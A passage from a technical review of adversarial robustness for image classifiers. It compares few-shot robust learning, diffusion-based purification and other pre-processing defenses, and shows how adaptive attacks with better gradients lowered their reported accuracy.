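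If the attack targeted only the classifier, the test was lenient on the pre-processing defenses. In the final version of the paper, the PGD procedure stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image. The attacked images would then lie just past the point where R2-D2's prediction changes, like the Carlini–Wagner images that super-resolution easily repaired in its original tests. A pre-processing defense that preserved the picture's content should have done well on them. Adversarial querying didn't have this advantage, because the attack targeted the same classifier that had to withstand it.

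If PGD differentiated through the cleaner, it may have had no useful gradient, because Defense-GAN's long search and the wavelet step both obstruct gradients. Whether or not it did, an attack designed for these cleaners might lower the robust accuracies of 23.00% and 28.05% further. A stronger attack had little effect on adversarial querying, whose robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks fell only from 31.52% to 30.31% when PGD was restarted from 20 random points.

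### The cleaners and the classifier may not have fitted together

Some of the accuracy may have been lost because the R2-D2 classifier was apparently trained on original images but tested on cleaned ones. In the original Defense-GAN tests, this mismatch lowered accuracy on pictures of clothing by about 8 points. The drop could be larger for CIFAR images, because their reconstructions are much worse.

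A few-shot defender could quickly reduce the mismatch by cleaning the 25 support images and fitting the linear layer to the cleaned versions. Goldblum and colleagues don't report whether they did this. Retraining the feature network on cleaned base-class images would take longer, because Defense-GAN would have to run its search on each one.

The super-resolution network had a more basic problem, which is that CIFAR-100 has no images as large as the ones it had to produce. A network that doubles an image's size would learn from CIFAR-100 by turning 16-pixel copies into the 32-pixel originals, but in the defense it has to enlarge the 32-pixel images themselves. Mustafa and colleagues, by contrast, used a network trained on large, sharp photographs. Their main results come from EDSR, although Goldblum and colleagues describe SRResNet as the network of the original defense.

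Enlarged images don't suit R2-D2 either. The classifiers in the original tests average features over the whole image, but R2-D2 passes the features from every position to the linear layer. A larger image produces a longer list of features, which a layer fitted to 32-pixel images can't accept. The team must have enlarged the support images as well, changed the network, or shrunk the cleaned images back to 32 pixels. Shrinking would have removed much of the protection, as it did when Mustafa and colleagues tried it after simple enlargement.

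### The amount of data never changed

Goldblum and colleagues suggest that a generative model or super-resolution network "may not be able to train on the little data available". Their experiment doesn't test this, because they report results only for defenses trained on all of CIFAR-100. They also don't report how well the same defenses protect an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, which would show whether few-shot learning makes any difference.

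Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that scarce data makes little difference to Defense-GAN, which did badly there too, although each class had thousands of training pictures. It probably fails on CIFAR-FS for the same reason, which is that the reconstructions no longer show the object. The Progressive GAN should have been able to produce a wider range of images than the original generator, but Bau and colleagues found that searching a large Progressive GAN for the right code mostly fails. The search may be easier in a version for 32-pixel images, which has fewer layers, but nobody has measured how much of the error on CIFAR-FS comes from the search.

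The practical advice still holds for these versions of the cleaners. They were trained on 60,000 images, including images of the new classes, yet adversarial querying performed much better using only the base classes. A cleaner trained only on the base classes, or on 25 support images, would probably have done worse.

### A denoiser trained on 500 images

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of this test. The closest experiment that varies the amount of data is in *DE-CROP*, by Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022). They put a denoiser in front of a fixed CIFAR-10 classifier and trained the denoiser on as little as 1% of the training set, or 500 images.

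Their starting point was *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), a pre-processing defense with a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of the incoming image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, denoises and classifies them all, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, R is a Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.25. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, so the result doesn't depend on how well someone designed an attack. But the distance is short. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR image has a length of about 1.74, seven times as much.

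Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that are classified correctly with a guarantee that extends at least that far. At distance 0, it is the accuracy on clean images. The table shows results with 500 training images and σ = 0.25. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| How the denoiser trained | Distance 0 | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
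| Standard method | 20.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 27.8% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| With the penalty, cropping and flipping | 29.8% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| DE-CROP | 57.6% | 27.2% | 9.2% |

With the standard method, certified accuracy fell steeply as the training set shrank from 50,000 images to 500, even though the classifier and the classes stayed the same. This is direct evidence that a shortage of training data alone can ruin a pre-processing defense.

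Klug and Heckel's denoisers needed only about 100 photographs, but those were far larger than CIFAR images. The standard denoiser here also learned to make the classifier give the right label, without having to restore the picture. There may be many ways to get the right labels that work on 500 training images but fail on new ones.

Augmentation helped much less than it helps GANs. Light cropping and flipping raised accuracy on clean images by 2 points, but combining several stronger changes lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 21.0%. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the classifier mislabels heavily altered images, which gives the denoiser wrong targets.

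DE-CROP instead gets more information out of the classifier. For each training image, it makes an adversarial example that lies just across a boundary between classes. It also makes a second image whose class scores fall between those of the original and the adversarial example. It then trains the denoiser so that noisy versions of all these images, once cleaned, produce nearly the same scores as the original. Adding the adversarial examples alone raised clean accuracy from 29.8% to 31.6%, and also adding the in-between images raised it to 48.8%. The remaining 9 points came from making the overall distribution of features in cleaned images resemble that of real ones.

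This worked because the classifier had already trained on all 50,000 images, so the denoiser could learn from it what it would otherwise have learned from the missing images. A new classifier trained on noisy versions of the 500 images did no better than guessing. With little data, cleaning images for a good existing classifier therefore worked much better than training a robust one from scratch.

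A few-shot defender also has a well-trained feature network, so a similar method might help. But 500 images are 20 times as many as a 5-way 5-shot task provides, and DE-CROP's classifier was already trained on the classes it had to recognize. A few-shot feature network wasn't trained on the task's classes, so it may guide the defense less reliably.

### Later robust few-shot methods

Most later work on robust few-shot learning changes the classifier, as adversarial querying does. *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) is a partial exception. Its method filters out an image's high frequencies, the fine detail where much of an attacker's change tends to lie, and trains a network to recognise the filtered images. At test time, it combines the network's answers for several filtered versions of each query. The filter is a fixed formula,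 so it needs no training images.

On 1-shot 5-way CIFAR-FS tasks, this method beat adversarial querying by 12.6 points in natural accuracy and 28.2 in robust accuracy, and took about a fifth of the time. Adding these gains to Goldblum and colleagues' published scores would give about 65% accuracy without an attack and 60.5% under PGD. A loss of less than 5 points would be remarkable for a network that never trained on attacked images, since Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost over 40 points on CIFAR-10.

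There are reasons to doubt the robust figure. The method's gain over an undefended classifier was 60.55 points under PGD and 62.05 under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is usually stronger. If the undefended classifier scored near zero under both, the defended one was more accurate under the usually stronger attack, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The network also adapts to each task's unlabelled query images before they are attacked, an advantage that R2-D2 doesn't have.

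*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) reports a few-shot classifier that resists changes of up to ε = 0.30. If ε limits the change to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, this is more than nine times the usual limit for colour photographs and large enough to wash out much of a picture's contrast. The classifier would need to be tested against attacks designed for it before anyone relied on this result.

Other recent methods start from vision-language models, which are trained on huge numbers of captioned images, and adjust only a small set of input vectors called prompts. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains these prompts on attacked images, using 1 to 16 images per class. After training on 16 images of each base class, its method beat earlier ones on new classes by more than 4 points in both natural and robust accuracy.

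The absolute scores are still low. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) compares prompt-tuning methods on 11 datasets, using a score that combines natural and robust accuracy. Its own method scored highest, at 19.96% with 1 image per class, 24.78% with 4 and 30.11% with 16.

Extra example images can help a detector more when it is under attack than when it is not. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) measures how often a detector rates an abnormal image as more suspicious than a normal one, where guessing gives 50%. On one dataset, going from 1 example image to 8 raised its robust detector's score from 96.4% to 98.2% without an attack, and from 65.1% to 82.6% under attack. On a harder dataset, the score under attack rose from 51.6% with 1 example to 62.0% with 8.

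## Can a model pretrained on other data make up for the missing images?

Pretrained models can only partly make up for the missing images. A diffusion model trained on a large collection can clean photographs of many kinds of object and leave them recognisable, which Defense-GAN failed to do on CIFAR-10. But the protection is smaller than first reported, as better attacks have cut the accuracy of the best-known diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to about 42%. That purifier was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and a purifier trained on pictures of food hardly protected CIFAR-10 images at all.

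### Adding noise and then removing it

DiffPure, which *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* introduced, cleans an image in two steps. It first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t rises from 0 to 1, so a larger t means more noise. A pretrained diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, with time running backwards from t to 0:

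$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\;d\bar w$$

The function β sets how fast noise is added and removed, and $d\bar w$ is a small amount of new random noise. The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. An ordinary classifier then receives the result.

DiffPure starts from a noisy image that still holds the rough layout of the photograph, such as a dark dog on pale grass, so the model only has to restore the detail. It doesn't have to search for a latent code, and its output isn't limited to what a short code can represent. Training also scores the model on how well it denoises every training image, so it is less likely than a GAN to leave out people or fences.

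In the eyeglasses test on face photographs, DiffPure scored 93.8% on clean images and 90.6% under attack, while the best StyleGAN2 cleaner scored 75.0% under attack. The attack was BPDA, which later tests found very weak against diffusion-based defenses.

### How much noise to add

DiffPure has to add enough noise to remove the attack without erasing the object. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise setting t from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered its accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0%, but raised its accuracy under the BPDA attack from 77.4% to 81.4%, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

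At t = 0.1, a standard noise schedule gives α ≈ 0.90. The attack is still clearly present in the noisy image, even though the noise typically changes each value by about 41 on the 0-to-255 scale and the attacker may change each value by only 8. This is because the noise is random in all 3,072 values, while the attack is one fixed pattern. Along the direction of that pattern, the noise still has a typical size of 41, but the attack can add up to about 420 (8 × √3072, slightly reduced by the mixing). The denoiser therefore has to discard the attack as something that doesn't belong in a photograph, and an attacker can look for changes that the denoiser will keep.

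The theory behind DiffPure is consistent with this. One theorem proves that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more different, but it doesn't say how similar they are at a given t. Another bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma\, C_s$$

Here δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with the amount of noise, and C and $C_s$ are constants. Adding noise increases the other two terms in the bound without reducing the first, which is the full length of the attack. For CIFAR-10 at t = 0.1, the bound is more than eight times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The bound therefore can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

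### How better gradients lowered the score

In the original test, DiffPure scored 70.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture and no extra training data scored 65.2%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier scored 40.9%.

DiffPure also worked better against unfamiliar attacks. One classifier trained against changes limited in the maximum norm scored 49.0% under such changes, 19.2% under changes limited to a Euclidean distance of 1, and 4.8% under an attack that bends the image slightly. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same attacks.

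The attacker in these tests knew the defense but had a poor gradient. Ordinary gradient computation stores every intermediate image, which takes too much memory for a long denoising process. The DiffPure evaluation instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This needs little memory, but the numerical solver limits the gradient's accuracy.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and this shorter process fits in memory. The attacker computes the gradient through it and uses that gradient against the full process. Each attack ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged 20 random draws per step. Accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% under the same attack with adjoint gradients.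 AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.6%, so it was a poor test of such a random defense. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, refined the surrogate attack and measured 45.8%.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient by saving each intermediate image and its random noise, then recomputing one step at a time while working backwards. This keeps memory use constant but takes about twice the computing time. They also purified each attacked image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs, because a single purification gives an unstable score. On one set of 60 images, three single-purification runs scored 48%, 57% and 58%.

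The table shows how the measured accuracy of DiffPure changed on CIFAR-10. All the attacks are white-box, with a budget of 8/255.

| Test | Attack and gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack, surrogate | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, surrogate | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Refined adaptive attack | 45.8% |
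| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, exact | 41.8% |

In Du and colleagues' tests, the same purifier kept 86.1% accuracy under BPDA, more than twice its accuracy under attacks using exact gradients. Diffusion changes images too much for BPDA's gradient approximation to work well. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks using exact gradients cut accuracy with ResNet-50 to 22%, though the test used only 100 images.

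### When the attacker can try again

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) criticize how most tests count successful attacks. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one try and fail on the next. Most earlier tests purified the final image once, but they purified it several times and counted the attack as successful if any version fooled the classifier. They also corrected errors in earlier gradient code. Accuracy fell below 17.19% under norm-bounded white-box attacks.

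Part of that drop comes from the stricter count. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on independent purifications of an image, it is right ten times in a row only about 11% of the time. The strict count suits a spam filter, where a sender can keep resubmitting the same picture, but the single-try score better describes a system that classifies each image once.

The natural remedy, purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote, helped against norm-bounded attacks. Kassis and colleagues then attacked with low-frequency changes, which shift neighbouring pixels together. To keep the pictures looking alike, they used a measure of perceived similarity instead of a fixed limit per pixel. Accuracy fell to nearly 0%, even with the vote. Random noise hides changes to separate pixels much better than it hides a smooth shift across a whole region.

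### How much of the protection is randomness?

The original DiffPure paper contained an early clue that the defense relied partly on randomness. Removing the randomness from the denoising steps while keeping the same model reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.6% to 39.9%, though natural accuracy rose slightly.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defender would use. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 71.9% under ordinary PGD to 23.7%. When the attacker didn't know the numbers and averaged over random draws instead, accuracy was 59.3%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, knowing the numbers lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%.

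Averaging helped less than expected because the best attack depends heavily on the noise. Attacks made for two different samples of noise had a correlation of only 0.08, and an averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack for the sample in use.

An attacker normally can't know these numbers, so 23.7% is too pessimistic for a defender who draws fresh noise in secret. It is a better measure of what the model itself contributes. Liu and Wei explain that contribution as compression. With the noise ξ held fixed, they compare how far apart two images are before and after purification:

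$$\text{compression rate} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x+\eta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

Here f is the purifier and η a small random change. A rate of 0.2 means that purification shrinks the change to a fifth of its length. The more a purifier compressed, the more robust it was:

| Noise steps, out of 1,000 | Compression rate | Accuracy, random numbers known |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
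| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

The compression mainly reduces changes that point away from the manifold of natural images and leaves changes along the manifold largely intact, as the linear version of Defense-GAN does.

### The best results so far

The highest recent scores come from methods that adjust the image repeatedly, using a diffusion model as a guide. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, add both light and heavy noise to the current image and denoise each version. The heavily noised version gives a smooth image $u_c$ with less of the attack, and the lightly noised one gives a detailed image $u_f$ that may keep more of it. The method moves the current image towards

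$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and repeats. With γ = 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.3% without an attack and 73.6% under one. With γ = 1.5, the figures were 93.1% and 87.0%. Raising γ to 3 reduced accuracy under attack to 55.8%.

The best version reached 88.6% under PGD with 20 random draws, in the maximum norm at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison scored 66.0%. This doesn't establish a large advance, because the attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images, a version that had scored 88.3% fell to 71.1%. A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes still scored 87.5%. However, training that extra model requires attacked images, which gives up part of the appeal of a purifier that anticipates no particular attack.

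Another result suggests that the first attack was too weak. The basic method scored only 69% against changes limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, almost 20 points less than at 8/255 in the maximum norm. The other purifiers in the comparison all scored higher at the Euclidean budget. The method may be unusually vulnerable to such changes, or the maximum-norm attack may have missed damaging ones. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the denoised versions raised the Euclidean score to 89%.

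The best score so far on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 87.5%. It was measured on 128 images, against an attack by the defense's own designers, and DiffPure's score fell when outside researchers attacked it.

Scores are much lower on harder data. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 29.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the maximum norm, under 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws. One version had 70.0% natural and 24.4% robust accuracy. With 100 classes, chance is 1%. Defense-GAN's natural accuracy was only 35.2% on much easier five-class tasks from the same dataset, so the diffusion purifier preserves far more of the picture.

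### What does the purifier borrow?

DiffPure used a pretrained diffusion model for its CIFAR-10 tests, but that model had been trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. This saved computing time but didn't test whether training on other kinds of images helps. A hospital with 162 tissue slides can't take the same approach with its own images, because a diffusion model trained on a small dataset tends to reproduce its training images.

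The most direct test of a mismatch between the purifier's training data and the classifier's comes from Du and colleagues. They protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same kind of purifier trained on one of three collections: CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, or a set of food pictures. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, and each score averages 50 purifications per image.

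| Purifier trained on | No attack | Under BPDA | Under PGD, exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 90.4% | 43.3% | 37.9% |
| Food | 82.8% | 36.9% | 7.7% |

The food model kept most CIFAR-10 pictures recognisable, probably because removing moderate noise depends largely on edges and textures that all photographs share, but it gave almost no protection. A defender who checked only clean images, or tested only with BPDA, would have greatly overestimated it. The extra pictures in CINIC-10 did no harm, which is encouraging for training on more varied data. But because CINIC-10 includes CIFAR-10, this result is little evidence that other data can make up for missing images.

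According to *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), purifiers can also make clean images harder to classify when those images differ slightly from the training data. A classifier usually trains on altered copies of its images and learns to handle such differences. A diffusion model pushes an image that differs from its training data towards the closest part of its training distribution, where the classifier may no longer recognise it. In few-shot learning, every new class falls outside the training data of a purifier trained on the base classes.

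### Purifying what an AI agent sees

Resolution can be as much of a problem as subject matter. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers on an AI agent that acts on the pictures it sees. In one task the agent answered questions about text in photographs, and in the other it picked a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The purifiers used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.

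Shrinking each photograph to that size, as existing purifiers do, made small text unreadable. On unattacked images, it lowered accuracy on the text questions by 35.7 points. Cutting the photograph into overlapping tiles and cleaning each at full resolution lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 purified copies. With single copies, the average loss was 10.8 points, so part of the improvement depended on extra computing.

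On the shop pages, the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product with a budget of 64/255, large enough for the change to be visible. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages. The purifier is a fast version of a method that adds more noise to the regions the agent attends to.

| Defense | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|
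| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The extra noise lowered accuracy on clean pages by about 2 more points. Against an unaware attacker, choosing the noise level separately for each image scored 56.7%, compared with 75.0% for a fixed level with the same clean accuracy. The smooth changes looked like ordinary picture content, so the estimated noise level barely rose.

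These are good results for a purifier on an unfamiliar task, but the product photos came from ImageNet, like the purifier's training pictures. The informed attacker also averaged only two random draws per step, while Lee and Kim used 20, and Lin and colleagues treat the scores as upper limits. The text photographs were less similar to the purifier's training data. Purification raised accuracy on them from 22.8% to 87.6% at an attack budget of 8/255, but only against an attacker who didn't know about the purifier.

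### Putting super-resolution before diffusion

A purified image is often further from the original than the attacked image was. In Liu and Wei's measurements on CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 moved images an average Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the originals, and purification increased this to 3.64. Structural similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The random noise shifts an image, and compression makes nearby images almost the same. The classifier can still label the purified image correctly if it shows the same object.

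*Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit the lost detail. Its method, PuriFlow, doubles the image's size with a super-resolution network, shrinks it back, and then applies diffusion. Park and colleagues compared a classifier's internal features for cleaned and original images. Super-resolution better restored the features in the early layers, which represent edges and textures, while diffusion removed more of the attack overall.

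| Test | Diffusion alone | Super-resolution, then diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD on the classifier only, 4/255 | 38.4% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack on the whole system, 4/255 | 40.9% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD on the whole system with averaging, 8/255 | 59.4% | 60.8% |

In the first test, super-resolution alone scored 30.7%. The combination gains 11 or 12 points in the two ImageNet tests but just over 1 point in the CIFAR-10 test, which uses the kind of attack that works best against diffusion. That test also used a different diffusion method, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. The AutoAttack results aren't directly comparable either, because Park and colleagues took the figure for diffusion alone from the original paper and used less noise in their own run.

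The first step also doesn't seem to need a learned network. With more noise and an attack on the classifier alone, putting a wavelet filter before diffusion gave 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet. EDSR, the network from the original super-resolution defense, gave 68.7%, and the best super-resolution network gave 69.5%. A defender without a suitable super-resolution network could therefore use the wavelet filter, which is a fixed formula, and lose less than one percentage point. A super-resolution network adds little time, since it takes about 0.01 seconds per image and diffusion takes about 1 second.

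### Cleaners that need few target images or none

DISCO (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) restores an image one pixel at a time. An encoder computes features of each pixel's neighbourhood, and a small network predicts the clean colour from them. DISCO trains on pairs of attacked and clean images and, like a super-resolution network, learns from small pieces of each one. Ho and Vasconcelos claim that it needs little data and transfers between datasets.

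But DISCO fails when the attacker follows the gradient through the whole defense. Lee and Kim found that this attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a budget of 8/255, compared with 47.2% under BPDA. Unlike DiffPure, DISCO has no randomness to make the attack harder. Its low data requirement is therefore useful only against attackers who don't know about the defense.

The deep image prior needs no training images at all. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky proposed it in 2017 for restoring damaged pictures. It starts with an untrained network f and a fixed random input z, and adjusts the network's weights until the output resembles the one image at hand:

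$$\min_\theta \; \|f_\theta(z) - x_a\|^2$$

A convolutional network fits smooth shapes and repeated textures sooner than noise. As in Defense-GAN's search, the defender has to stop the fitting before the output reproduces the attack, and the right time to stop varies from image to image.

As a defense, it has two weaknesses. It requires training a network from scratch for every image, and that network should fit smooth, low-frequency attacks first. The training loop also obstructs an attacker's gradient, much as Defense-GAN's search did, so a high score under BPDA or an attack on the classifier alone would be little evidence of robustness.

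DAD, from the same team as DE-CROP, is designed for a defender who has a trained classifier but not its training data. It first detects attacked images, using a detector trained on an unrelated dataset and then adapted to the unlabelled images that arrive in use. It then removes the high frequencies from each suspicious image and passes the rest to the classifier. DAD sets the filter's strength separately for each image, since a stronger filter removes more of the attack but also more of the object.

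On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 91.4% of attacked images. DAD raised a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.4%, with almost no loss on clean images. The attack targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter could confine the change to low frequencies and try to evade the detector too. DAD++, the 2023 successor, replaces the detector's yes-or-no decision with a graded one, which helps in borderline cases, but it still relies on the same low-frequency filter.

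### Which shortage does each option address?

The table matches each option to the three kinds of scarcity.

| Option | Whole dataset is small | Only the new classes are short of images | No target images, but a borrowed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier trained on the defender's images | No, it tends to copy them | Possibly, if trained on the base classes | No |
| Borrowed diffusion purifier | If its training pictures are similar | If its training pictures cover similar objects | Yes, with the same condition |
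| Super-resolution, then diffusion | Same as for borrowed diffusion | Same as for borrowed diffusion | Same as for borrowed diffusion |
| DISCO | Yes, against unaware attackers | Yes, against unaware attackers | Possibly, against unaware attackers |
| Deep image prior | Yes, but robustness is uncertain | Yes, but robustness is uncertain | Yes, and it needs no borrowed model |
| DAD and DAD++ | Yes, against unaware attackers | Only with a classifier for the new classes | Yes, if unlabelled images arrive in use |

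Diffusion purification is most likely to work when only the new classes are short of images. The base classes of CIFAR-FS contain about 38,400 images, not far below the 50,000 used to train the CIFAR-10 purifiers, and these images have the same source and size as those in the new classes. A purifier trained on them would be applied to new objects in a similar style, a much smaller difference than that between food images and CIFAR-10.

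A purifier trained on everyday photographs could fail on a small medical dataset as the food model did, while still leaving clean images readable enough that the purifier looks safe. DAD avoids that mismatch by adapting to the images it receives, but it needs a steady supply of them, and a few-shot task may have only a handful of query images.
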